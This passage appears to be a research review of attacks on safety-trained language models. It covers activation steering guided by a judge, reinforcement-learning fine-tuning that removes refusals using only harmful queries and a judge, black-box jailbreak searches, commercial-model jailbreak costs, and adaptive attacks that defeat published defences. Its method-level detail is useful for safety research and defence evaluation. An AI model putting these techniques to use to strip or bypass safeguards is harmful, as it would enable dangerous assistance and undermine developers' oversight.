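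Another possible concern is that the fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge both guided the attack and helped to score it, so the attack may have learned to raise that judge's scores without becoming more harmful. That judge gave the attack the lowest score, 0.58 compared with 0.69 and 0.84 from the other two. This alone is weak evidence against overfitting, because the judge also gives the older method lower scores than the others do. But on the nine models that both methods could steer, the new method's lead was also smallest with this judge (0.30, against 0.36 and 0.43), and overfitting to the judge would produce the opposite.

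The judges are reasonable choices. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, the fine-tuned judge's scores differed from human ratings by 0.084 on average. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) also finds that StrongREJECT agrees well with human labels and that HarmBench is competitive.

### What the judge adds

The new attack changes how strongly the attacker steers and how they find the direction. Chen and colleagues added these changes one at a time, which shows what each input contributes. The table gives scores averaged over the three judges, for all 12 hardened models and for two of them separately.

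| Version of the attack | Queries of each kind | Judge guides the attack | All 12 models | Llama 3 with circuit breakers | Mistral after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifier-based steering | 100 | no | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| With better control of the steering | 100 | no | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| With better control and more queries | 871 | no | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| With better control and judged replies | 100 | yes | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.60 |

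The earlier method performs so badly mainly because it pushes the activations too hard. Activations are much larger in some layers than in others, so a push that suits a late layer can overwhelm an early one and make the output incoherent. Scaling the push to each layer, along with two smaller changes to where it applies, raised the average from 0.05 to 0.44 with no additional data. The higher figure is the best available estimate of what an attacker can do to these hardened models with queries alone.

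The remaining possible problem was the direction. Chen and colleagues raised the number of queries from 100 of each kind to 871, but the average rose only from 0.44 to 0.46, which suggests that the small sample was not the whole problem. The confound would produce this result, because the additional 771 pairs still contrast harmful topics with harmless ones, and averaging over them only gives a more precise estimate of the same mixture.

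The average hides large differences between models. Extra queries tripled the score on Llama 3 with circuit breakers, the defence that disrupts activations, but lowered it on eight of the other 11 models. Without that model, the average would have fallen from 0.46 to 0.45.

Chen and colleagues instead got the missing comparison from the model itself. The attacker steers the model with the first, noisy direction, and it answers some harmful queries but not others. A judge labels each reply as helpful or unhelpful, and the attacker sorts the activations by the label of the reply they produced. Both groups now come from harmful queries, so much of the difference in topic and ethics between them disappears. The attacker can then compute a better direction and repeat the process.

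This raised the average from 0.44 to 0.70. It used at most 1,100 sets of activations, compared with 1,742 for the larger pool of queries, so the gain did not come from having more data.

However, the judge here both labels the replies and picks the best direction from all the rounds. The new examples also come from a steered model, whereas the extra queries in the larger pool went to an unsteered one. The ablation does not measure how much each of these contributed.

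Another experiment suggests that the labels are essential. When Chen and colleagues made the judge mark every reply as unhelpful, the attack matched its normal performance on only one of the unlearning models, which gave mostly unhelpful replies anyway. When they made the judge far too lenient, the attack collapsed. They describe the judge as the most laborious part of their method, and it can make mistakes. For example, it may score a detailed disclaimer higher than a long harmful answer that the length limit cut short.

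The data paragraph of the paper's threat model omits the judge, although the attack that scored 0.70 depended on it. The summary of contributions does mention an "off-the-shelf annotator", but a reader who relied on the threat model alone would think an attacker with only queries could score 0.70, when the experiments support a score closer to 0.44.

The judge matters less against general-purpose models. Angular steering, an earlier method that rotates the activations and uses only the two query sets, averaged 0.66 on the seven general-purpose models, compared with 0.80 for the method with the judge. Most of that gap comes from one model on which angular steering almost completely failed. The two methods also had close results on two of three models protected by AdaSteer, a defence that also uses steering. The methods differ in more than the judge, so these comparisons are only a rough guide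 to the judge's value. Still, an attacker who can choose which open model to target can probably do without a judge at this stage.

### Steering methods that need target responses

Some steering methods need more than queries. Chen and colleagues exclude methods that find the steering direction by optimisation, because these need target responses. They regard such methods as a form of fine-tuning that trains very few parameters.

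Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, provide a clear example. For each question *q*, their method needs a response *y*⁺ that shows the desired behaviour and a response *y*⁻ that shows the opposite. Slightly simplified, it searches for the vector *v* that minimises

−Σ log σ( β log [Pr(*y*⁺ | *q*, *v*) / Pr(*y*⁺ | *q*)] − β log [Pr(*y*⁻ | *q*, *v*) / Pr(*y*⁻ | *q*)] )

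Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the steered model may move from the original. Each fraction compares the probability of a response with steering to its probability without it. The loss falls when *v* makes the desired response more likely and the opposite one less likely.

An attacker can easily get *y*⁻, because the model's own refusal will do. But the attacker cannot compute the first fraction without *y*⁺, a compliant answer to the harmful query. The search also needs gradients. The method therefore breaks both limits that Chen and colleagues set.

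On Llama-2-7B-Chat, steering with the resulting vector raised the attack success rate from zero to 73%. Arditi and colleagues reached 80% on the same model with queries alone and no system prompt. The queries and judges differ, so these results do not show which method is better, but they suggest that an attacker does not need target responses to reach a high success rate on that model.

Cao and colleagues also tested two older methods that compute the direction from examples with answers attached. In one of them, each example is a multiple-choice question and the answer is just a letter. This method formally needs responses, but an attacker can supply them without any expertise. Both older methods had a success rate of zero. Cao and colleagues explain that the model may not act in line with the attached answer. In one example, they attached the option to keep a hoard of gold secret, and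 the model went on to recommend honesty.

### Why the results concern open models

Steering needs white-box access, so it does not work through a commercial chatbot. Chen and colleagues therefore limit their claims to "bare" models, excluding complete systems such as chatbots. A company can also check prompts and replies with separate filters, which changing the model's activations would not disable.

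The findings might not hold for the companies' models even if an attacker could access their internals. Arditi and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to proprietary or larger models. Chen and colleagues report that steering raised the average scores of two small open models from 0.09 to 0.86 and from 0.28 to 0.84. Both models reason at length before they answer, which some researchers had expected to make jailbreaks harder.

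Chen and colleagues also turned steering into an attack through a model's ordinary inputs. For models that accept images, they searched for an image that reproduces the steered model's activations. Submitting such an image with harmful queries to one of the reasoning models produced an average score of 0.92, slightly higher than the score from steering the model directly.

Anyone who can upload a picture could use the finished image, but making it requires gradients from the model, which the attacker doesn't have under the paper's main threat model. Chen and colleagues built and tested each image on the same open model, so their results don't show whether one would work on a commercial service. An attacker who has only a list of harmful queries and a chat window can't use any of these methods directly.

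## Can a judge replace the missing responses?

An attacker who can train a model and has a judge mostly doesn't need target responses. Reinforcement learning requires only a score for each model output, whereas supervised harmful fine-tuning requires a written answer to every query. For example, an attacker who can't write a convincing sick note and has no examples can still train a model to produce one if the judge can distinguish a convincing note from a refusal.

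### From imitation to reward

In each round of training, the model writes several replies to the same harmful query and the judge scores them. Training then makes the high-scoring replies more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. Microsoft points out that developers commonly use the same technique to make models better behaved; the attacker only changes which replies the judge scores highly.

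In the notation used so far, the two kinds of training have these objectives:

Supervised: minimise over θ: −Σᵢ log Pr(*y*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ; θ)

Reward: maximise over θ: Σᵢ E[*J*(*h*ᵢ, *r*)], where the model with weights θ writes *r* in reply to *h*ᵢ

E is the average over the replies the model might write. The attacker's response *y*ᵢ appears only in the supervised objective. The reward objective uses the query, the judge and the model's own reply.

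Most of the studies below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that compares each reply with the others to the same query. If the model writes *k* replies, GRPO gives reply *r*ⱼ the weight

*A*ⱼ = (*J*(*h*, *r*ⱼ) − average score of the *k* replies) / spread of the *k* scores

In *Bait*, Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) write a simplified version of the training loss as the ordinary supervised loss on each of the model's replies, multiplied by this weight. Training on it makes the better replies more likely and the worse ones less likely. In effect, the judge makes the model's own replies usable as training data.

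Suppose the model writes eight replies to the request for a sick note. Seven are flat refusals, and one declines but mentions what such notes usually contain. If the judge scores that one slightly higher, training makes replies like it more likely, and one of the next eight may go further. *Fight Fire with Fire* (Cao, 2025; a different Cao from the lead author of the steering paper discussed earlier) gives an example of this progression. At the first training step, the model refused a request outright and scored 0 out of 10. At step 10 it still declined but added some harmless tips and scored 2, and by step 20 it complied and scored 9.

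### The same queries with and without responses

*HarmRLVR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether a judge can replace responses. The researchers attacked Llama-3-8B in two ways, both using the same 64 harmful queries from a public benchmark. For supervised training, an uncensored model wrote a response to each query. For reward training, the attacker had a judge but no responses. They then tested both models on 820 other harmful queries and counted only replies with the highest harmfulness score.

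Supervised training on all 64 query-response pairs gave an attack success rate of 84.28%. Reward training, which uses a judge instead of the responses, gave 96.86%, and 89.10% with only 10 queries. It also did better than supervised training on the other four models tested, by 4 to 15 percentage points.

These results show that the attacker didn't need responses. They are weaker evidence that a judge is better than responses, for several reasons. The uncensored model's responses may not have been very good, and Liu and colleagues did not vary their quality. The supervised models often kept disclaimers or avoided a direct answer. The two attacks used the same queries but different amounts of text. Reward training lets the model learn from many replies to each query, while supervised training repeats one. Liu and colleagues also report each attack at the point in training where it was most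 harmful, which is fair to both, but a supervised attacker would need a judge to find that point.

Model judges also supplied both the reward and the evaluation, with Qwen3-8B guiding training and GPT-4o-mini scoring the final replies. Using a different model for each task helps, and Liu and colleagues report strong agreement between GPT-4o-mini and human raters. However, reward training directly optimises a model's harmfulness ratings, so it may benefit more than supervised training from any scoring tendencies the two judges share. The term "verifiable rewards" in the method's full name is a stretch, because the reward is a model's rating, whereas in mathematics a program can check an answer against the correct one.

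A second comparison used different judges and far more data. In *Token Buncher*, Feng, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained three models on 4,000 harmful queries, either with answers from a public dataset or with a judge. Both attacks ran on the same hardware and took under an hour. On every model, training with the judge did better than the best of three strengths of supervised training. The lead was between 1 and 13 percentage points on HarmBench and between 7 and 13 on the StrongREJECT queries.

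The more important difference may be what the model can still do afterwards. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, with retained usefulness measured on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems.

| Attack on Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful replies on HarmBench | Correct answers on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 89.4% |
| Supervised, weakest | 22.8% | 87.6% |
| Supervised, strongest | 44.0% | 49.4% |
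| Reward | 45.0% | 89.2% |

Feng and colleagues describe a strict trade-off for the supervised attacker, who could have a capable model or a harmful one but not both. The trade-off did not appear on Ministral-8B, where the weakest supervised training was almost as effective as the strongest and left maths scores intact. The results of Liu and colleagues are also mixed. Supervised training lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on general tasks by 12 percentage points, while reward training did not lower it at all. On three of their five models, however, accuracy after the two attacks differed by no more than a percentage point.

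Feng and colleagues also wrote a test of malicious questions that require expert knowledge. Before any attack, the three models answered about 15% of these correctly, presumably because they refused most of the rest. Reward training raised this to between 50% and 65%, while the best supervised result for each model was between 30% and 52%. The judge never supplied an answer, so most of the increase must come from knowledge the models already had. Supervised training may have raised scores less because imitating someone else's answers overwrites some of that knowledge.

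### Attacks with one query

Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GRP-Obliteration*, reduced the attacker's data to a single harmful query with no response. The Microsoft team trained 15 open models of 7 to 20 billion parameters on one fairly mild request about misinformation. They scored each attack by multiplying its success rate by the share of usefulness the model retained, so an attack that worked by breaking the model would score badly. Training on the single query averaged 79%, compared with 81% for a full set of queries.

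Training on that request also affected unrelated topics. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, gave harmful replies to 13% of the queries in a 44-category benchmark before the attack and 93% after it. Russinovich and colleagues suggest that training changed something the categories share. They also had another model, Gemma 3 12B, rate how harmful 100 requests were, and its average rating fell from 7.97 before the attack to 5.96 after it, on a 0 to 9 scale. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, steering along the refusal direction tended not to change a model's judgement of harmfulness, so the two attacks may work on different parts of the model.

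The study has no supervised baseline, so it provides little evidence about whether a judge works better or worse than responses. Its main comparison is with the direction-removal method of Arditi and colleagues, which averaged 69%. The study used publicly released models that others had modified with this method, so some of the gap may reflect how well those people applied it. On GPT-OSS-20B, direction removal succeeded more often on three of the five safety benchmarks. Reward training did much better on the other two, including 46% against 18% on StrongREJECT.

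Cao had already claimed, in a study mainly about defence, that one to five queries were enough. Cao also claimed that the harmfulness scores of three models rose from 0–2 to 7–9 on a ten-point scale within 50 training steps. In the published results, two of the three reached 8 or more by then, but Qwen2.5-7B was still at 2.5 and needed 200 steps to reach 7.9. The experiment used 20 queries in each of two domains, biochemical hazards and cybercrime, so it doesn't test the claim about one to five queries.

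Cao's scores are also the hardest to interpret, because the same kind of reward model trained the attack and scored it, and no test measured whether the replies were useful. In a sample reply from late in the attack, an undefended model answers a chemistry question with a useless string of repeated phrases. A high score could therefore mean that the model had learned little beyond what the judge rewards.

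| Study | Harmful queries used in training | Comparison with responses | Who scored the final replies | Retained usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 64 (10 to 314 in other tests) | yes | a different model from the training judge | classification, maths, conversation |
| Feng and colleagues | 4,000 | yes | two models, neither used in training | maths, general knowledge |
| Russinovich and colleagues | 1 | no | each benchmark's own evaluator | six benchmarks, included in the score |
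| Cao | 20 per domain (1 to 5 claimed) | no | the kind of reward model used in training | not measured |

### What the attacker still needs

Besides a query, an attacker in these studies needs a model they can train, computing power, a judge that will do the job and a target that sometimes gives a partly compliant reply.

Training a model's weights used to require downloading the model, but companies now also rent out reinforcement learning. The customer supplies the queries and the scores, and the provider generates the replies and updates the weights. Huang and colleagues attacked a model through Tinker, one such commercial service, and put the cost of such attacks at as little as $20. The harmfulness score of GPT-OSS-20B on HarmBench rose from 0.25% to 79.2%. Anyone can download GPT-OSS-20B, so the service saved the attacker from needing hardware but didn't provide access to a new model.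 The risk would be greater with a model that is available only through the service. The attacker never uploads a harmful answer, which leaves less for a filter to catch, but the provider still receives the queries and generates every reply.

Attackers can easily find a judge, because models that refuse a harmful query will often still grade an answer to it. Liu and colleagues used Qwen3-8B both as their judge and as one of the five models they attacked. Before the attack, it fully complied with at most 10% of the queries on either test set, yet it scored replies well enough to train a copy of itself to comply with about 94%. Russinovich and colleagues used GPT-4.1, a commercial model from OpenAI, as their judge. This is the best evidence that a judge can replace the missing responses, at least when it only has to recognise compliance and detail. It doesn't show whether a judge can recognise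 a correct answer.

A judge can also depend on responses that someone else collected. Feng and colleagues used a judge that was a small model trained on a large set of safe and unsafe question-answer pairs, so their attacker benefits from collected responses without holding any. Liu and colleagues instead gave a general-purpose model written instructions, which avoids this dependence.

Training needs a partly compliant reply because of how *A*ⱼ is calculated. If every reply gets the same score, each score equals the average, and training has no reply to reinforce. Suppose one reply in a hundred is partly compliant. Eight replies to a single query have only about an 8% chance of including one, but eight replies to each of 64 queries almost certainly will. A larger set of queries therefore makes it more likely that training can start, though a single query can be enough if the model's refusals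 vary or the attacker keeps sampling.

Feng and colleagues prove a general version of this. The training signal is at most a constant times √*H*, where *H* is the entropy (roughly, the variety) of the model's replies. As *H* approaches zero, so does the signal, whatever judge is used. Supervised training has no such limit, because the attacker can supply responses the model would never have written.

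The same limit seems to apply to defenders. Liu and colleagues tried to repair the attacked Llama-3-8B by reversing the judge's scores so that refusals scored highest. The attack success rate fell only from 96.86% to 96.48%, while the model's conversation score fell from 7.73 to 2.73 out of 10. The same procedure worked very well on a model that had no dedicated safety training but already refused many of the queries. They conclude that safety training is superficial and hard to restore. A simpler explanation is that the attacked model hardly ever refused, so the reversed judge had almost no refusals to reward.

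Reward training is also limited to what a model can already produce. Russinovich and colleagues attacked an image generator using 200 sexual prompts, which raised its rate of harmful images for such prompts from 56% to nearly 90%. The effect on violent and disturbing images was smaller and less consistent. They suggest that a text model usually has the knowledge and withholds it, whereas an image model may lack some concepts. If so, a judge could not replace responses for material the model never learned.

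### Which defences carry over

Defences built for supervised attacks vary in how well they work against attacks that use reward training. SafeLoRA, which corrects a model's weights after fine-tuning, works almost as well against reward training as against supervised training. At its stronger setting, it cut the average harmfulness of Llama-3-8B from 4.81 to 3.12 after supervised training and from 4.96 to 3.33 after reward training, on a scale of 1 to 5. This makes sense, since SafeLoRA acts on the change in the weights, however the attacker produced it. Like the defence of Goel and colleagues, it only helps a company that controls the fine-tuning.

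Defences that prepare a model before release do worse. T-Vaccine, one of these, reduced the success of supervised training on the 64 queries by 14.7% and that of reward training by 6.7%. Feng and colleagues found that the protection from four others (RepNoise, CTRAP, Booster and SEAM) disappeared within 50 steps of reward training. Most such defences simulate a supervised attack and train the model to resist it. With a judge, the model tries different replies and can change in ways that the simulation did not cover.

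Booster kept some protection on the smallest model, where it held accuracy on the expert-knowledge questions to about 23% after a GRPO attack, compared with 50% without a defence. But it had also lowered the model's maths score from 81% to 58% before any attack, so some of that resistance probably comes from the model being weaker.

Cao's defence against the attack is reward neutralisation, which makes refusals so short and uniform that the judge has no basis for ranking one above another. The defender trains the model on 60 to 80 harmful queries per domain and rewards it for refusing without explanation or detail. After 200 attack steps with new queries, the three defended models scored between 0.0 and 2.0, while the undefended ones scored between 7.3 and 9.0.

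The idea fits the mathematics, but the evidence is thin. Cao argues that the defence works because every reply earns a low reward. But GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, so even a small difference between two poor replies can produce a strong signal. The defence therefore has to make the scores nearly identical as well as low. Cao also trained and tested the defence one domain at a time and did not check whether the models stayed useful. The published sample from a defended model is a garbled half-sentence rather than a refusal. It gives the attacker nothing, but a developer would want to know how often the model responds like that to ordinary questions.

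Feng and colleagues' defence, TokenBuncher, applies the same principle and is better tested. It reduces the entropy of replies to harmful queries and adds noise to the model's unlikely tokens, so that an attacker who pushes the model away from its refusal gets nonsense. Across three models and four reinforcement learning methods, at most about 2% of replies were harmful after the attack, and scores on ordinary tasks stayed within three percentage points of the original. The defence was weaker on queries unlike those used to build it, such as requests wrapped in role-play, where about 14% of replies were harmful. Feng and colleagues did not compare it with reward neutralisation.

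Target responses become useful again against this kind of defence. An attacker who has some can start with supervised training, which does not depend on varied replies, and then switch to training with the judge. Liu and colleagues found that this made the attack on undefended models faster at first but no more successful in the end. Feng and colleagues found that it could restore harmful behaviour in models defended by TokenBuncher, but that it substantially reduced their general ability.

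A company that rents out training has another defence, because the attacker has to connect the judge to the company's system. In Bait, the provider mixes some harmful replies of its own with the model's and checks whether the customer's scoring favours them. If it does, the provider reverses the reward. The defender therefore needs a supply of harmful responses. Huang and colleagues report that an attacker who knew about the test and marked down suspicious replies also marked down some of the model's own, which spoiled the training signal.

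## What if the attacker sees only the model's replies?

Most people who try to jailbreak a commercial chatbot have only black-box access. They start with a harmful query and have to work out the rest from the model's replies. Their success depends largely on how much they can learn from each reply and how many attempts they can make.

### What each reply reveals

The attacker learns least from a bare refusal. If a service returns the same message whenever it blocks a request, each attempt reveals only whether it was blocked, which is at most one bit of information. An attempt yields less when its outcome is predictable, averaging about 0.08 bits if one prompt in a hundred gets through. The attacker can still guess, vary the wording and keep whatever works, but can't tell from a failed attempt what to change.

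Some commercial services come close to this. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, a technical report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) sent 360 harmful requests to four leading models without any jailbreak. The service for Claude Fable 5 blocked every request before the model replied. The service for Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked nearly all the biology requests but almost none of the others, so an attacker would mostly see replies from the model itself.

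The full text of a reply shows the attacker how a prompt failed. A model asked for a fake sick note might refuse outright, offer a letter for the patient to sign, or write a note with no diagnosis. Each failure suggests a different change to the prompt. The attacker can make the change by hand or have a helper model do it, as in the published attacks PAIR and TAP.

A judge's scores let software compare thousands of attempts, keep the best and produce variations on them, though they add no new information from the target, since the judge reads the same text as the attacker. The attacker can also use the scores to train a helper model that writes prompts, as Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) do in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*. This training changes only the attacker's own model, unlike the reward training in the previous section.

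A single score doesn't show why a reply failed. The judge that Tan and colleagues use also rates relevance, specificity and completeness, and the helper model receives those ratings. With ten messages per request, their attack succeeded on 84.4% of requests to five open models, compared with 72.6% for TAP, the best of three older attacks. On three smaller commercial models, its lead over TAP was 4 to 11 percentage points, and it succeeded on only 19% of requests to the most resistant model, Claude Haiku 5.5. Their attack also changes how the search moves between approaches, so richer feedback may explain only part of the lead.

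The scores that guide the search can also be wrong. Limbach and colleagues had people check the replies and found that automated judges overstated success rates by up to 213%, enough to make a true rate of 10% appear as 31%. An attacker with such a judge would waste attempts improving replies that only look harmful.

Token probabilities are the most informative feedback. Suppose a change to the prompt raises the chance of a compliant first word from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The attacker will almost certainly see a refusal both times, but the probabilities show that the change helped. An attacker with a target prefix to measure can then alter the prompt a little at a time and keep every improvement. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats black-box attackers who see probabilities separately from those who see only text. A company can put its users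 in the second group by not returning probabilities.

### Trying until something works

An attacker can also ignore most of the feedback and make many attempts. *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of this approach. In the paper's attack, LIAR, a helper model writes *N* different additions to the harmful query without using the results of earlier attempts. The attacker sends each version to the target and keeps the one with the highest reward.

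Let ρ₀ be the distribution of additions that the helper model writes, and ρ* the distribution that an ideal attacker would use. Their theorem is

gap ≤ KL(ρ*, ρ₀) / (*N* − 1)

The gap is how far LIAR falls short of the ideal attacker. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the ideal additions differ from the helper's usual ones. According to the bound, the gap shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, and a helper that already writes effective additions needs fewer attempts.

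However, the bound cannot hold in general if the gap is the plain difference in average reward, as the paper first defines it. (The theorem writes the gap with a tilde.) Suppose one addition in a million works, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. KL is then ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, so with 100 attempts the bound is 0.14. But 100 attempts would find the working addition only about once in 10,000 attacks, while the ideal attacker would always use it, so the true difference is almost 1. The theorem therefore can't be used to predict how often an attack will succeed.

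The theory also requires more data than the experiments use. Its reward is the log-probability that the target model assigns to a particular response, so the attacker would need both that response and the model's token probabilities. In practice, LIAR needs only the harmful query, a helper model (the researchers used GPT-2, a small model from 2019) and a judge that can recognise an unsafe reply.

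Across six target models, including Vicuna and Llama 2, LIAR succeeded on 32.7% of queries with one attempt, 60.0% with ten and 79.5% with 100. If every query had the same 32.7% chance on each attempt, ten attempts would have succeeded on 98% of them. The slower rise suggests that some queries work almost immediately while others fail nearly every time. Repetition is therefore more useful to an attacker who would accept an answer to any query on a list than to one who needs a particular answer.

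Repeating the same prompt rarely works against current commercial models on dangerous topics. Timm and colleagues sent each of their 360 unaltered requests ten times. Grok 4.5 complied at least once for 15 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol for one each, and Claude Fable 5 for none. These rates are far below the 83% that Chouldechova and colleagues got from 50 samples of much milder queries on Llama 2. The experiment doesn't test LIAR, which varies the prompt.

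### What the attempts cost

LIAR can write 100 prompts in under 15 seconds, whereas GCG takes about 15 minutes to produce one suffix. But the attacker also has to send LIAR's prompts to the target, and a company may notice 100 attempts at the same forbidden request. GCG tests far more candidates (512 at each of 500 steps, according to Nasr and colleagues), but on a copy of the model that the attacker controls. For this reason, Limbach and colleagues count messages to the target separately from computing.

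*A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) makes the budget part of the threat model by limiting computation, measured in floating-point operations, and how far a prompt may depart from natural text. The second limit represents a filter that blocks gibberish such as GCG's suffixes. The revised version, *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, uses only the text limit to determine what counts as a jailbreak and reports computation alongside.

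To measure naturalness, they counted how often each token follows another in a collection of a trillion tokens. The perplexity of a stretch of *W* tokens is

( ∏ 1 / Pr(*w*ₙ | *w*ₙ₋₁) )^(1/(*W* − 1))

where the product runs from the second token to the last. Rare pairs of tokens raise this number. A prompt passes if every stretch of eight tokens stays below a threshold, which they set so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass.

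The filter blocked almost every prompt from GCG and from PRS, which makes random changes to a suffix and keeps those that bring the model closer to a compliant opening. Five attacks were then adapted to consider only prompts that pass the filter. On average over ten open models, PRS succeeded on 82% of queries with the filter and 89% without it, while GCG succeeded on 24% with it and 28% without. The three attacks designed to write natural text lost little or nothing, but none succeeded on more than 19% of queries.

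PRS is clearly the strongest attack in this comparison, but as in the comparison of TASO and GCG, the attackers did not hold the same data. PRS places the query inside a template from earlier work and uses token probabilities, while PAIR uses only the model's text replies. Each attack also has its own stopping rule, so some leave much of the computing budget unused.

A defence can also increase the computation an attack needs without making it less successful. On 50 queries to Llama 2, PRS succeeded 62% of the time against both this filter and one based on Llama 2's own perplexity, but the second took about 4.5 times as much computation. Boreiko and colleagues argue that the extra computation creates a false sense of security. They have a point, because either attack would probably take no more than a few hours on one data-centre GPU.

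The text limit also causes problems for ordinary users. The filter rejected 0.3% of the test queries in English, but 29% of the same queries in German and 69% in Finnish.

An attacker's budget can also be measured in expert time. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months, though testers eventually jailbroke every system they tried. Computing budgets don't measure this change, because experts spend much of their time thinking of what to try.

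### How much known techniques help

FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard gives unusually direct evidence on the value of experience. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 jailbreak techniques that an attacker can combine. Most came from papers, code repositories and online communities, and FAR.AI developed a few itself. The team adapted most of the public ones because companies tend to block exact prompts once they circulate.

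Software then combined the techniques into 1,000 random attacks, and one experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses) designed another 500. Both sets used the same techniques, so the main difference between them is the red-teamer's sense of what tends to work.

The team tested the attacks in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one domain. To save money, the team tried each attack on eight requests per domain, then on 24 others, and dropped it from a domain if it succeeded on fewer than half.

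| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 (6.3%) | 18 (1.8%) | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | 385 (77.0%) | 231 (46.2%) | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated cost of finding one by random search | $58 | $278 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

Per attempt, the expert was about 12 times as successful as random search on Grok and 26 times as successful on Gemini. A random searcher would need about 56 attempts on average to find a universal jailbreak for Gemini, and the expert about two. Timm and colleagues describe the expert's yield as roughly ten times as high, which understates the advantage because the expert had half as many attempts.

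The expert did best in the domains where random attacks also did best, and found no successful attacks on the two models that resisted random attacks. The techniques the expert favoured most also raised success rates in the random test, so a patient beginner could probably learn many of the same preferences by trial and error. But there was only one expert, so it is hard to say how large an expert's advantage usually is.

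The $58 and $278 figures are the average spending per universal jailbreak found. In the technical report, random search found no universal jailbreak in biology on any of the four models, and those it found in other domains tended to work in only one. These results don't support the claim in FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that $58 was enough for an attack that worked across every domain tested.

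The announcement also gives a cost of $24 for cyber on Grok, whereas an appendix to the report gives $206. The $24 appears to be another simple average. The $206 is an estimate of what an attacker would spend to find and confirm a first jailbreak, adjusted for near-duplicates. Cyber is Grok's weakest domain according to the announcement, but the most expensive of the four that failed according to the appendix. Grok is cheaper to break than Gemini by either measure, so the ranking of models is more reliable than the price for any one domain. Both measures assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software.

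The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are good evidence that these models resist this kind of attack, but they don't rule out a universal jailbreak. If the 1,000 random attacks were a fair sample, finding none would still be compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.3%. FAR.AI counts over 100 million possible combinations, so as many as 300,000 could work. The $14,200 figure comes from similar reasoning and is a lower bound on the average cost of a random search. An attacker could spend less with luck or a better method.

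The automated evaluator also missed some of the replies that human reviewers counted as successful: 23.6% overall and 33% in biology. If the biology misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked every time would score only about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as a universal jailbreak. They can't be spread quite evenly, since the expert found ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks is weaker evidence of robustness in biology than in cyber, where the evaluator missed 11%.

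The biggest limitation is that none of the attacks adapted to the target's replies. Timm and colleagues left out iterative searches because of their cost, but acknowledge that such searches can be particularly effective against the most robust models. In September 2026, OpenAI said its newer GPT-6 Astra was significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. If so, OpenAI's own tests presumably found weaknesses in Sol that FAR.AI's did not.

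### Does the attacker know the defence?

The perplexity filter stopped GCG and PRS almost completely until Boreiko and colleagues adapted the attacks to it. A defence can therefore look strong just because the tester assumed the attacker knew nothing about it.

*AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) sets out three levels of attacker knowledge. The paper's defence inserts punctuation at selected points in a user's prompt before the model reads it, to disrupt the patterns that many jailbreaks rely on. A defence-unaware attacker writes prompts for the unprotected model. A defence-aware attacker knows that a defence of this kind is in place but not which rule it follows. A rule-aware attacker knows the exact rule and can refine prompts against it.

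Reš and colleagues tested the defence on 33 open models with 22 types of attack. The most common score for harmful help fell from 10 out of 10 to 2, while the average score on ordinary questions fell only from 8.62 to 8.35. But they prepared all the attacks without the defence in mind, so the results apply only to an attacker who is unaware of it. They acknowledge this and claim no robustness against an attacker who has the rule.

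That attacker may not be so unusual. The defence applies the same rule to every model, and the paper includes a diagram of the rule. If a company used the defence as published, anyone who found out could look up the rule in the paper.

Attackers can also use feedback from the model's replies as a partial substitute for knowing what the defence is. A search that keeps the prompts that get the best replies will favour prompts that survive the added punctuation. Limbach and colleagues call such attacks "adapting", to distinguish them from "adaptive" attacks that a person designs for a particular defence.

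Nasr and colleagues argue for assuming that the attacker has full knowledge and ample computing power. They follow a principle from cryptography, usually credited to Auguste Kerckhoffs, that a system should remain secure even when the enemy knows how it works. They chose an attack to suit each of 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The papers that introduced these defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

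For example, one of their attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, a defence that adds an optimised instruction to the prompt. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 participants found successful attacks in every scenario. Several of the 12 defences target prompt injection, in which text planted in a document or web page hijacks the model, so the 90% figure covers more than jailbreaks. The lesson applies to both, because the original tests had the same fault of relying on old attack prompts or on generic searches with small budgets.

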